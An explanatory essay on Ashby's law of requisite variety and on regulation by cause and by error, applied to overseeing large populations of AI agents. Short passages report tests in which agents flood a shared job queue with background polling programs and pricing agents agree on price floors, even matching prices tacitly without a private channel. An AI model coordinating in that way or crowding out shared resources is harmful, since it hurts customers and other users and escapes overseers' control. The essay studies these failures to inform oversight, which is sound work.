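# Requisite variety and error-controlled regulation as a basis for governing unpredictable systems

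## What regulation means in cybernetics

In cybernetics, regulation means keeping a quantity within limits despite disturbances. An oven thermostat does this, and so does the human body, which holds its temperature steady through summer and winter. Regulation is difficult when nobody can predict what the system will do. One example is a large group of interacting AI agents, which organisations have begun to build.

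An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, buying things or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) characterise an agent by a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They use "plans" as shorthand for producing output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the tools agents can use. The loop makes even one agent hard to predict, because its next action depends on the outcome of the last. When many agents interact, the outcomes each one observes also depend partly on what the others do.

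Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a group of agents was asked to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. Retrying when a queue is busy is reasonable for one program but ruinous when many do it at once. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

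*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "emergent multi-agent risks" for collective failures that arise from agents' interaction and that nobody could predict by studying any single agent. It is debatable whether the jammed queue strictly qualifies, since an engineer who knew about network congestion might have predicted it. But an engineer can know that congestion is possible without knowing which of many possible failures will occur, or when. Whoever is responsible for the system has to keep it within bounds whether or not the failure fits the definition.

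Cybernetics offers a way to reason about such systems without predicting them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field, defined it as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Most of the terms below come from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester, and later taught at the University of Illinois. He wanted to know what principles govern restoring a sick organism to normal function when it is far too complex to understand fully. He begins by asking about all the things a machine could do, rather than what it will do here and now. An observer can often count the possibilities without knowing which will occur.

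### The parts of a regulated system

Ashby's simplest example is a water bath, a tank of water that a thermostat keeps warm. Suppose the water has to stay between 36 and 37 °C.

A *disturbance* is anything that would push the temperature out of that range if nothing counteracted it, such as a splash of cold water, a draught or a cold object lowered into the bath. The *regulator* is the part of the system whose responses are meant to keep the temperature in range, here the thermostat and its heater. The *environment* is the conditions the regulator has to work within, such as the volume of water, the rate at which the bath loses heat, and how far a given heater setting warms it. The *outcome* is what the disturbance, response and environment together produce. The *essential variables* are the quantities that must stay within limits for regulation to succeed, here only the temperature. The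 *acceptable set* is the range of values the bath's owner will tolerate, 36 to 37 °C.

The process then runs in rounds. A disturbance arrives, the regulator responds, and the environment produces an outcome that depends on both and is either in the acceptable set or outside it. Ashby treats the environment as a table that gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. For example, if a technician lowers a cold flask into the tank, the water might settle at 35 °C with the heater on low and at 36.5 °C with the heater on high. The regulator cannot change the entries in the table and can only choose the response. It works well if it matches its responses to the disturbances so that every outcome falls in the acceptable set.

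The word "essential" comes from biology. Ashby asks what it means for a mouse to survive an encounter with a cat. The mouse may end up with its head turned this way or that, warmer or cooler, with two ears or one, and still be a living mouse, but not if it is in four separate pieces. Survival therefore means that the mouse's state stays within a certain set. Ashby describes that set by the few variables that must stay within physiological limits, while everything else about the mouse can vary.

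The analyst decides where one part ends and the next begins, and a first attempt may be wrong. If the mains voltage fluctuates, so that the same heater setting gives different amounts of heat, the table no longer has a single entry for each combination. Ashby's remedy is to redraw the boundary so that the voltage counts as a disturbance. The voltage still fluctuates, but the new boundary shows that the regulator has more to deal with than its designer thought. There can also be several disturbances at once, or several essential variables. A cyclist copes with traffic and gusts together, and an automatic pilot has to control yaw, pitch and roll.

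### Telling a good regulator from a bad one

Ashby imagines choosing between two water baths to buy. He runs each for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. Model A's record rises and dips, and from the dips he can work out when something cold went in. Model B's record is nearly flat. He would buy B because its record gives him no information about what happened to the bath that day.

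A good regulator blocks the information that would otherwise pass from the disturbances to the essential variables. If someone in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is failing. Passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty. A family with a skilled provider may go through hard times without noticing them.

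Ashby requires that the bath's temperature stay within close limits and that those limits be the ones somebody wants. A bath that stayed at 50 °C all day would show no trace of draughts or cold flasks in its temperature record, but it would fail the second requirement if somebody wanted a different temperature.

A regulated variable can have a flat record while other parts of the system change constantly. A driver on a winding lane keeps the car at almost the same distance from the verge by constantly turning the steering wheel. In the water bath, the heater has to respond to every disturbance to keep the water temperature steady, so the heater's record would be full of activity. Anyone judging a regulator needs to be clear about which variable they are looking at.

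### The tortoise and the fencer

*Buffering*, one of two extreme ways of blocking a disturbance, is passive absorption that needs no decision by the regulator. A tortoise's shell, for example, weakens blows and bites so much that they hardly affect its soft tissues. Tree bark, a seal's blubber and the human skull protect in a similar way. Thick insulation round the water bath would also be buffering, because it would weaken every draught without anything having to detect one.

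Ashby's example at the other extreme is a fencer in a deadly duel who wears no armour and relies on parrying. The fencer has to watch the opponent for information and meet each attack with a suitable movement. If the fencer is good enough, the result resembles the tortoise's, and essential variables such as blood volume stay where they would have been without the duel. But the fencer has to take in a great deal of information to achieve this, while the tortoise needs almost none.

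The two defences fail in different ways. A shell stops unforeseen attacks, however fast, as long as they are not too strong for it. But the defender cannot adapt it once something gets through. Skilled counter-action can deal with attacks that would crack a shell, but only if the defender can tell them apart, has a parry for each, and is quick enough. Most real systems use both. The water bath has walls as well as a heater. Unlike the fencer, who can see an attack coming, the heater usually acts only after the temperature has begun to fall.

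### Variety and entropy

Ashby used *variety*, the number of distinguishable states that something can take, to measure how much a regulator has to cope with. The sequence c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters but only three different ones, so its variety is three.

Variety is often easier to work with in bits, which are found by taking the base-2 logarithm of the count. A yes-or-no question has a variety of 1 bit, and a pack of 52 cards has a variety of log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Using logarithms turns multiplication into addition. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex, while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. The farmer distinguishes 3 bits (log₂ 8), his wife distinguishes 1 bit (log₂ 2), and together they can sort chicks into 16 classes, which is 4 bits.

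Variety depends on what the observer can distinguish. Ashby gives the example of a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close up can distinguish 64 signals, but one too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Similarly, a regulator that cannot tell two disturbances apart cannot respond to them differently, however many responses it has available.

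Variety treats a state that occurs every day and a state that occurs once in ten years as equals. *Entropy*, a measure that Ashby took from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, also allows for how likely each state is. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

British traffic lights show four combinations: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. The variety is therefore four, or 2 bits. Suppose they last 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. A motorist arriving at a random moment sees red with probability 25/60, or about 0.42, and green with the same probability. The other two each have a probability of 5/60, or about 0.08. Red and green contribute about 0.53 bits each and the other two about 0.30 each, so the entropy is 1.65 bits. (Ashby rounds the probabilities first and gets 1.63.) If all four combinations were equally likely,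 the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four states.

Entropy is the better of the two measures for estimating how much information a regulator must usually handle. But a rare disturbance adds very little to the entropy and can still ruin whatever is in the bath, so an owner who cannot tolerate a single failure has to count rare disturbances as fully as common ones.

Ashby was also wary of applying Shannon's results to new subjects, because they rest on assumptions that commonly hold in telephone engineering but often fail in biology. One is that the probabilities cover every possibility and add up to 1, since entropy can't be calculated from an incomplete list. This seriously restricts its use for the systems discussed here. Entropy works well when we know the possibilities but not which will occur next, but unpredictability is worse when we can't list them all, and even a plain count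 of states then gives only a lower bound.

### Where the goal comes from

The theory of regulation covers how to hold a variable steady, but not which variable to hold or at what value, so it doesn't explain why the water should be at 36 to 37 °C. Ashby makes this explicit by adding a controller, who sets the regulator's target. A perfect regulator produces whatever outcome the controller chooses, regardless of the disturbances, so it works equally well for bad goals and good ones.

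Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in newer terms in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They call whoever sets the goals the "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach them the "system", and they define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, which is close to Ashby's acceptable set. The entity must also be able to change its goals later. If the dial on a water bath is stuck, for example, the bath may still regulate well, but at a temperature its users no longer want.

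Natural selection chose the essential variables of living things, because organisms that let those variables drift too far did not survive. For a population of AI agents, some person or body has to choose them, and the choice can be contentious. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. If price is the essential variable, a seller who wants it kept above a floor will consider this successful regulation, but customers will consider it a cartel.

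Three ideas build on this vocabulary. The law of requisite variety sets the minimum variety of responses a regulator needs to hold an outcome steady against a given variety of disturbances. The second idea is the distinction between cause-controlled regulation, which acts on a disturbance before it affects the outcome, and error-controlled regulation, which acts on a deviation that has already appeared. The good-regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, concerns the sense in which a regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. All three bear on whether human institutions can keep large, fast populations of AI agents within acceptable limits. Anthropic observes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient, and thinks it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber interactions between people before anyone understands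 how to make the agents' interactions go well.

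## The law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety is a lower limit on how much an outcome varies when a regulator has too few responses for the disturbances it meets. Ashby proves it with a two-player game and tells the reader to forget about regulation until the proof is finished.

### The table game

The players, D and R, can both see the table below. D moves first and chooses a row. R sees which row D chose and then chooses a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

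| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also get *b* every time, or *c*, so Ashby describes R as having complete control of the outcome. In the water bath example, the rows are disturbances, the columns are heater settings, and the table is the environment.

R does less well with other tables. In one of Ashby's, which has five rows and four columns, every row has an *a*, so R can always get *a*. But two rows have no *b*, and no row has a *c*. The game becomes too easy if D never plays the fifth row, because the third column has an *a* in every other row and R can play it every time without looking at D's move.

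To get a general result, Ashby sets the easy tables aside and keeps only those in which no column has the same outcome twice. R can't hold the outcome still in such a table by repeating a move, because a new row in the same column always gives a new letter. His example has nine rows and three columns. With the columns in a different order, it looks like this:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
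| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

Suppose R wants as few different outcomes as possible over many rounds and doesn't mind which they are. R can get *k* from row 1 with α, from row 2 with β and from row 3 with γ, which uses all three columns. A fourth *k* would have to be in one of those same columns, but no column contains the same outcome twice. R therefore has to let in a second outcome at row 4.

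The same goes for any other letter. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so with three columns it can cover at most three rows. Nine rows therefore need at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. The law in its simplest form is that, with *r* rows and *c* columns, R cannot keep the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

The law rules out fewer than three outcomes for this table, but R cannot always reach the minimum. The best R can do here is five, because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter and each therefore needs its own outcome. The letters *k*, *b*, *c*, *j* and *h* are enough to cover all nine rows.

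### The law in bits

Let V_D, V_R and V_O be the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, all in bits. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

In the nine-row game, V_D is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and V_R is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The variety of the outcomes must therefore be at least 1.58 bits, which is again three outcomes. When V_D is fixed, only raising V_R can lower this minimum, which Ashby expressed as "only variety can destroy variety".

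Ashby also proves the law for entropy, so that it covers disturbances that arrive continually and with unequal probabilities. H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) that of the responses, and H(E) that of the essential variables, which are the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. H(D,R) is the joint entropy of the disturbance and the response.

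Ashby replaces the rule against repeated outcomes with the assumption that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof then takes four steps.

1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal H(D,R).
2. By the assumption, putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) cannot make the right-hand side smaller. So H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), and the right-hand side is now H(R,E).
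3. The joint entropy of two variables is never more than the sum of their separate entropies, so H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E). It follows that H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).
4. Subtracting H(R) from both sides gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) raises the lower limit on H(E). Suppose R plays the three-row game by picking a column at random, and D's rows are equally likely. H(D) and H(R) are both 1.58 bits, but so is H(R|D), because knowing the row doesn't help in guessing the column. The lower limit on H(E) is then 1.58 bits, the same as if R had played one column every time. If R instead plays a different column for each row, H(R|D) falls to zero and the limit becomes H(D) − H(R), which is also zero. A regulator's variety therefore helps only to the extent that it depends on the disturbance.

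Making some disturbances rare reduces the lower limit on the outcome's entropy but not the lower limit on the number of different outcomes. Suppose D in the nine-row game plays row 1 on 92 per cent of occasions and each other row on 1 per cent. H(D) falls from 3.17 bits to 0.64. If R keeps one column for row 1 and divides the other eight rows equally between the remaining columns, the lower limit on the outcome's entropy is only 0.16 bits. But at least three different outcomes will still eventually occur.

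### When the environment absorbs part of the disturbance

Ashby next lets outcomes repeat within a column. In the five-row table, D has five moves, but if R played the first column every time, only three outcomes would occur. The environment absorbs some of the variety without any regulation by R, as insulation does for the water bath. Repeated outcomes represent this buffering in the mathematics.

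If every outcome appears *n* times in each column, one outcome can cover up to *n* × *c* rows, and R needs at least *r*/(*n* × *c*) outcomes. In bits, with K standing for log₂ *n*, this becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − K − V_R

Ashby's printed book has V_R as the last term. The 1999 web edition mistakenly has log V_R, which would take the logarithm twice. The entropy version changes in the same way. Ashby weakens the assumption to H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, and if the regulator always responds the same way to the same disturbance, the limit becomes H(D) − K − H(R).

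A designer usually needs to solve the formula for the regulator's variety, which must be at least V_D − K − V_O, where V_O is the variety of tolerable outcomes. Suppose 64 different disturbances would each leave a water bath at a different temperature, and the owner tolerates four of those temperatures. The disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the tolerable outcomes have 2, so the heater needs at least 4 bits, or 16 settings. If insulation gives the disturbances in each group of four the same effect, K is 2 bits and the minimum drops to four settings.

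### The regulator as a communication channel

A regulator takes in information about the disturbance and passes it on to the environment through its response. Ashby therefore treats the regulator as a channel and restates the law as a limit on how much variety it can remove from the outcome, which is no more than it can carry. This version applies both to single moves and to rates in bits per second.

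Ashby works through the arithmetic in two exercises. In the first, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second, so it needs 10 bits a second. Its optic nerve has 100 fibres that carry 20 bits a second each, for a total of 2,000, or 200 times what it needs. In the second, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions each second. Together these carry about 6.3 bits a second. Ships with such controls normally stay safe in practice, so he infers that gusts, traffic and shoals do not usually bring more than 6.3 bits a second of disturbance.

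A regulator that has to follow changing orders also needs capacity to carry those orders. In a third exercise, a controller has to send instructions to the outcome at 20 bits a second while a disturbance produces 5 bits a second, of which the environment absorbs all but 2. The regulator then needs to receive at least 2 bits a second about the disturbance and 20 from the controller, and to pass on 22.

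The channel version corresponds closely to a result of Shannon's about noisy messages. Suppose somebody sends 0s and 1s equally often down a line that changes one symbol in every hundred. Shannon measured the information lost as the uncertainty about the sent symbol that remains once the received symbol is known, which he called equivocation. For this line it is 0.081 bits per symbol, so 0.919 bits of the original 1 bit get through. The error rate doesn't measure this loss, because a receiver who tossed a coin for each symbol would get half of them right without receiving any information.

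The sender can repair the damage by adding a second channel that carries corrections. Under Shannon's Theorem 10, this channel can remove no more noise than the information it can carry. With a capacity of at least 0.081 bits per symbol and a suitable code, it can bring the errors as close to zero as the sender likes.

Ashby matches the law to Shannon's theorem term by term. The noise corresponds to the disturbance, and the correction channel to the regulator. The message corresponds to a constant, which has zero entropy, because the owner of the water bath wants to "send" the same temperature forever. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), Ashby explains that he found the law while working on regulation in biology and only afterwards saw its relation to Shannon's theorem. He then discusses what the two results imply for extremely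 complex systems.

The match with Shannon's result gives the limit on a regulator a well-understood mathematical basis. Shannon also showed that errors can be brought close to zero, but this part carries over less easily because it requires either time for the encoder to accumulate many symbols or capacity beyond the minimum. A thermostat may have neither the time nor the extra capacity when a cold flask is already in the tank.

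### The general and his signallers

Ashby's exercise about a general applies the channel version of the law to a human organisation. The enemy has ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of ten million. The general receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day in a code that carries 2 bits per letter. Together they transmit 576,000 bits a day, about one-seventeenth of the enemy's variety. Ashby calls this "grossly insufficient" for complete regulation.

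He then supposes that the general has complete intelligence but can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day. That is 360,000 bits a day, or about one twenty-eighth of what he would need. Because information has to get both in and out, the smaller of the two figures is the limit, and the general can personally answer at most 3.6 per cent of the enemy's variety. With 174 signallers he could receive all of it, but he could still dictate only 360,000 bits of orders. Ashby illustrates the same distinction with rain on a windscreen, which restricts what reaches the driver, and a jammed rudder, which restricts what the helmsman can do.

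The exercise is about complete regulation, in which the general meets every distinguishable manoeuvre with its own reply. Real generals can win battles without contradicting the law because many manoeuvres don't need their own reply. Suppose the general only has to know whether each division is advancing, holding or withdrawing in each hour of the day. That is 10 × 24 × log₂ 3, or about 380 bits, which his signallers could send in 20 seconds. He also has officers who can act without asking him. The calculation doesn't show whether distinguishing three possibilities an hour for each division is enough to avoid defeat, which is a military question.

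### Is the law empty?

Ashby notes that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, so no new device or electronic circuit could overturn it. He compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. Elsewhere he compares it to the conservation of energy, which is a little misleading because physicists had to find out by experiment that energy is conserved.

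Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and denies that it is generally applicable. In his view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases and may miss options when they design a controller. He accepts that it offers one strategy among others, which may suit particular control problems.

Dewhurst and Ashby both think the law is true by logic alone. It can still be useful, just as a postman with ten letters can use the fact that they won't fit into nine pigeonholes with one letter in each. Experience has to settle whether a real case meets the theorem's conditions. Someone who wants to apply the law has to list the disturbances, decide which outcomes to tell apart and which to tolerate, and find out how much information the regulator can take in and act on. They also have to estimate K, for instance by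 holding the response fixed and counting how many outcomes occur. Any of these steps can go wrong. If ships with the controls in Ashby's exercise kept running aground, the theorem would still hold, but his estimate of the disturbances might be wrong.

Dewhurst's warning is most useful when applied to K. Nearly every apparent counterexample, such as a tortoise whose one shell protects it from a hundred kinds of blow, disappears once K is large enough. An analyst who sets K afterwards to whatever value makes the inequality hold has predicted nothing. A designer who leaves K out may buy a more elaborate heater when insulation would have been enough.

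Ashby's application of the law to Hitler shows the difference between the theorem and a claim about the world. People commonly said that Hitler's control over Germany was total. Ashby replies that, by the law, Hitler's power as a regulator came to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He adds that the future must test whether this is true, and that its chief virtue for now is that it is exact. Only the application needs such a test, because the theorem owes nothing to experiment. Yet Ashby counted neither the disturbances that Germany faced nor the bits that one man can handle, so the claim is less exact than it sounds.

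### Why enough variety may still not be enough

A regulator with less than the minimum variety cannot hold the outcome as steady as its owner wants, but having the minimum does not guarantee success. In the three-row game, R has three columns, which is just enough. Suppose R always answers 1 with α, 2 with β and 3 with γ. The responses are as varied as the disturbances and depend on them completely, but the outcomes are *b*, *c* and *a*, as varied as if R had done nothing.

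There are 27 ways to assign a column to each of the three rows, and only one gives *a* every time. Another always gives *b* and another always gives *c*, so a player who wanted *a* would lose every round with either. Similarly, a skidding car's tail can slide left or right and the driver can steer left or right, so the skid and the steering each have 1 bit of variety. A driver who always steers the wrong way has as much variety as one who steers into the skid.

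*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states as a separate principle that a regulator must know which action suits which disturbance. Without that knowledge it has to try actions blindly, and the more actions it has, the less likely a random one is to work. A regulator that is given more actions therefore also has to become more selective. In a game with nine rows and nine columns, where every row has exactly one *a*, there are 9⁹ (about 387 million) ways to assign a column to each row, and only one of them always wins. Ashby's entropy formula partly covers this principle, because its H(R|D) term penalises responses that do not depend on the disturbance, but it has no penalty for responses that depend on the disturbance in the wrong way.

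Sometimes no response works, as when R's goal is *c* and *c* is not in the table. A regulator with enough responses and a correct rule for choosing among them can also fail by responding too late. In the game, R sees D's move and replies before the outcome is settled, but the thermostat in a water bath cannot respond before a disturbance changes the water's temperature.

### Must a regulator be as complex as the system?

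Many popular accounts overstate the law. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, from the publisher Triarchy Press, says that regulation is possible only if the regulating system is as varied and flexible as the system it regulates. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* is closer to Ashby, stating that a controller's variety sets an upper bound on the variety it can control.

A regulator has to match the variety of disturbances that would reach the essential variables, less whatever variation the owner tolerates. The size of the regulated system does not appear in the inequality. A thermostat with two states, on and off, can keep a bath warm even though the water has an astronomical number of possible molecular arrangements, because almost none of the differences between those arrangements affect the temperature.

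Another of Ashby's exercises shows how far this can reduce the number of responses. A butler is expecting one guest but doesn't know which of three it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar has whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these, gin for Mrs B and sherry for either Mr A or Mr C. He doesn't have to tell the two men apart, and the other ways the guests may differ don't affect his choice.

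The popular version of the law has some truth to it, because a complicated system often brings more disturbances than a simple one and so often needs a more versatile regulator. Ashby points out that when nobody can start a system from a standard state, its initial state counts as part of the disturbance. He also gives the example of a signalman who handles several trains at once. Any one train would be easy to handle, but the disturbance is the whole pattern in which they arrive, and three trains that can each come from any of four directions make 64 patterns. How much more versatile the regulator must be depends on which differences reach the essential variables.

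For a large population of AI agents, this means that an overseer's capacity should be compared with the number of different disturbances, not the number of agents or of messages between them. Most of the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's jammed queue were retries, which could have counted as a single disturbance for someone who only wanted the queue to keep moving.

### Loose applications and their critics

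Some readers of Ashby object to how freely management writers and social theorists have used the law. Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (1968), found that many references to the law have only a tenuous connection with what Ashby wrote or distort it altogether. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) judges the law's use in managing institutions and whole nations to be "more art than science". These complaints are fair when a writer cites the law without saying what the disturbances are, which outcomes matter or how many of either there are. Such a writer is presenting a hunch, perhaps a sensible one, as if it had the authority of a theorem, and by the same standard Ashby's remark about Hitler is also a hunch.

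*Self-organisation in human dynamics* (2002) makes a different objection, that the law encourages managers to suppress variety in order to manage it. Ashby's talk of destroying variety can be read that way, and an organisation can satisfy the inequality by making its people more alike. But regulation has to reduce variety only in the essential variables, and this may require a great deal of variety elsewhere. Ashby uses this point to explain why higher animals have sensitive skins and an instinct for play and curiosity, which bring in more variety than they immediately need. An animal that shut out all this variety would lose the information it uses to protect itself. The law gives a manager no reason to prefer uniform staff to more capable supervisors, a choice that depends on costs and on how the people concerned want to live.

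The same paper argues that variety is extremely difficult to control when chaotic and self-organising processes generate it. Such variety also makes the law harder to apply, because the inequality needs a figure for V_D. Ashby's press photographer, who has twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, knows that the camera must have at least twenty settings. A regulator cannot count the disturbances in advance if its system keeps producing new kinds, and each new kind may raise the number of responses the regulator needs.

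## Regulating by cause and regulating by error

In the table game, R sees the disturbance and responds before the outcome is settled. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this cause-controlled regulation. It suits a regulator that can recognise each disturbance. If the system keeps producing new kinds of disturbance, the regulator may have no information to act on until something has started to go wrong. Conant and Ashby call acting at that point error-controlled regulation.

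### Two routes for the information

Both kinds of regulator need information about the disturbance. In cause-controlled regulation, this information goes straight from D to R, while in error-controlled regulation it reaches R only after passing from D through the environment to the outcome.

Ashby describes a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike as reacting to the threat rather than to the disaster. A water bath's thermostat, by contrast, responds to a cold flask, a patch of sunlight or an open door only through its effect on the water's temperature. The body regulates its oxygen supply in a similar way. A prolonged shortage of oxygen in the tissues raises the number of red blood cells, whether the shortage comes from heart disease or from a move to the mountains.

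The longer route loses information as well as time, because R receives only the information that remains after passing through the environment. A thermometer reading of 36.2 °C is the same whether a draught or a flask caused it. Organisms and institutions often use a direct route when one is fast enough. Some nerve fibres have sheaths that speed up their signals, and a sense of smell lets an animal prepare for an encounter in advance. Port staff who learn by cable that a ship is carrying perishable cargo can prepare before it docks.

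Conant and Ashby use a cow to illustrate both kinds of regulation. The cow's brain has an error-controlled centre that makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when the blood cools. When the cow is exposed to a stream of icy air, a sensitive recorder in the brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body starts making heat before the blood can cool. If the error-controlled centre worked alone, the blood temperature would fall first and then recover. That centre ordinarily acts only as a reserve.

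Whether a regulator works by cause or by error depends on which variable it is meant to protect. In a gas-heated incubator that Ashby describes, a capsule swells as the air warms and cuts down the flame. The capsule responds before the eggs have warmed, so it acts before there is an error in their temperature. But if the aim is to keep the air temperature constant, the same capsule is an error-controlled regulator. Likewise, cold air is a cause with respect to the temperature of the cow's blood, but it has already produced an error in the temperature of the skin.

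### Why one round of error control achieves nothing

Ashby found that an error-controlled regulator achieves nothing if the table game allows only one round. D again picks a row, but R never sees it and must choose a column based on the outcome alone. As before, no column in the table contains the same outcome twice.

Suppose two different rows led to the same outcome. R would see the same thing in both cases and so would play the same column. That column would then contain the outcome twice, but no column in the table repeats an outcome. Different rows must therefore lead to different outcomes, so the outcome varies exactly as much as the disturbance, whatever rule R follows.

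For example, in the three-row game from the previous section, α, β and γ give *b*, *a*, *c* in row 1, *a*, *c*, *b* in row 2 and *c*, *b*, *a* in row 3. Suppose R plays β when the outcome is *a*, γ when it is *b* and α when it is *c*. The only outcome consistent with this rule is *a* in row 1, *b* in row 2 and *c* in row 3. R gets *a* in one row out of three, the same as if it played β every time.

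Under these rules, R's move depends on the outcome and also helps to produce it, so the two must settle together within a round. If R waits until the outcome is final, its move comes too late to change anything. Buffering, in which each outcome appears *n* times in every column, reduces the number of outcomes, but leaves no fewer than there would be if R played a single column throughout.

Ashby also gives a simpler argument that doesn't need the table. Suppose R is holding the essential variables steady. R gets its information about the disturbance only through those variables, so the steadier they are, the less information it gets. If they never changed, R would get none of the information it needs to keep them steady, so its success can only be partial. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a later version of the argument, whose conclusion is that an error-controlled regulator is "fundamentally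 incapable of being 100 percent efficient".

### Small errors as information

Many regulators don't need to be perfect. They can use the information from small errors to prevent large ones. A land animal, for example, passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst. If it reverses its dehydration halfway, Ashby counts this as regulation, even though the animal has been uncomfortable.

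This works because thirst differs from the table game in two ways. Degrees of thirst lie on a scale, whereas in the game the outcome *b* is no nearer to *a* than *c* is. Thirst is also regulated over many rounds, so an error in one can guide the response in the next. Powers (1994), in *Underpinnings of PCT; Systems Theory and PCT*, complained that Ashby treated behaviour as if it came in "little either-or packages" and had only a sketchy understanding of control systems. (PCT is perceptual control theory, Powers's account of behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives.) The complaint fits the impossibility proof, but Ashby turns to continuous scales immediately after it.

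A simplified water bath shows how much error control can achieve. Let x(t) be the water's deviation from 36.5 °C at the start of round *t*. The heater's response removes a fraction *g* of that deviation, where *g* is the gain, or how strongly the regulator responds to an error of a given size. During the round, a random shock w(t) warms or cools the water. The next deviation is then

x(t+1) = (1 − g)x(t) + w(t)

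The shocks average zero, are independent of one another and have variance s². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The variances of independent quantities add, so if V(t) is the variance of the deviation,

V(t+1) = (1 − g)²V(t) + s²

For any gain between 0 and 2, the variance settles at s²/(g(2 − g)).

| Gain | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | grows without limit |
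| 0.1 | 5.26s² |
| 0.5 | 1.33s² |
| 1 | s² |
| 1.5 | 1.33s² |
| 2 | grows without limit |

With no response, the shocks accumulate and the variance rises by s² each round. It rises just as fast with a gain of 2, because the heater turns every deviation into an equal one on the other side. The best gain is 1, which removes the last deviation entirely and leaves only the newest shock. No rule based on past temperatures can do better, because the next shock is independent of everything the regulator has measured. These results assume that each response takes full effect within the round, and late responses make regulation worse.

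Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.2 °C. After 100 rounds with no response, the standard deviation of the water temperature is 2 °C, and the water is usually outside the range of 36 to 37 °C. With a gain of 1, the standard deviation of the temperature stays at 0.2 °C. If the shocks are normally distributed, the water leaves the range in about one round in 80. Insulation that halved every shock would cut this to about one round in 1.7 million, so a little buffering can make feedback much more effective.

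A cause-controlled regulator that detects each shock in advance can do even better. If the water starts at 36.5 °C and the heater exactly offsets every shock as it arrives, the deviation is always zero, so its variance is zero.

Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, analysed this difference in general terms. As Conant and Ashby summarise the result, error control conserves the information that flows from the disturbance to the outcome, while cause control can lose it. In the example, anyone who knows the gain and has the temperature record can work out every shock, because w(t) = x(t+1) − (1 − g)x(t). Feedback keeps the record in a narrow band around 36.5 °C without erasing this information. Under perfect cause control the record is flat, so nobody could recover the shocks from it. Error control can be useful despite the impossibility proof because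 it keeps the temperature close to the target, even though there are still as many possible temperature records as sequences of shocks.

Conant describes error-controlled regulators as coding devices that use constraints in the sequence of inputs. A constraint is a regularity that makes the real variety of disturbances smaller than it first appears. Independent shocks have no such regularity, so a variance of s² remains. Suppose instead that the best prediction of each shock is 0.9 times the one before. A regulator that works out the last shock from the record can then cancel the predictable part of the next, which leaves a variance of 0.19s².

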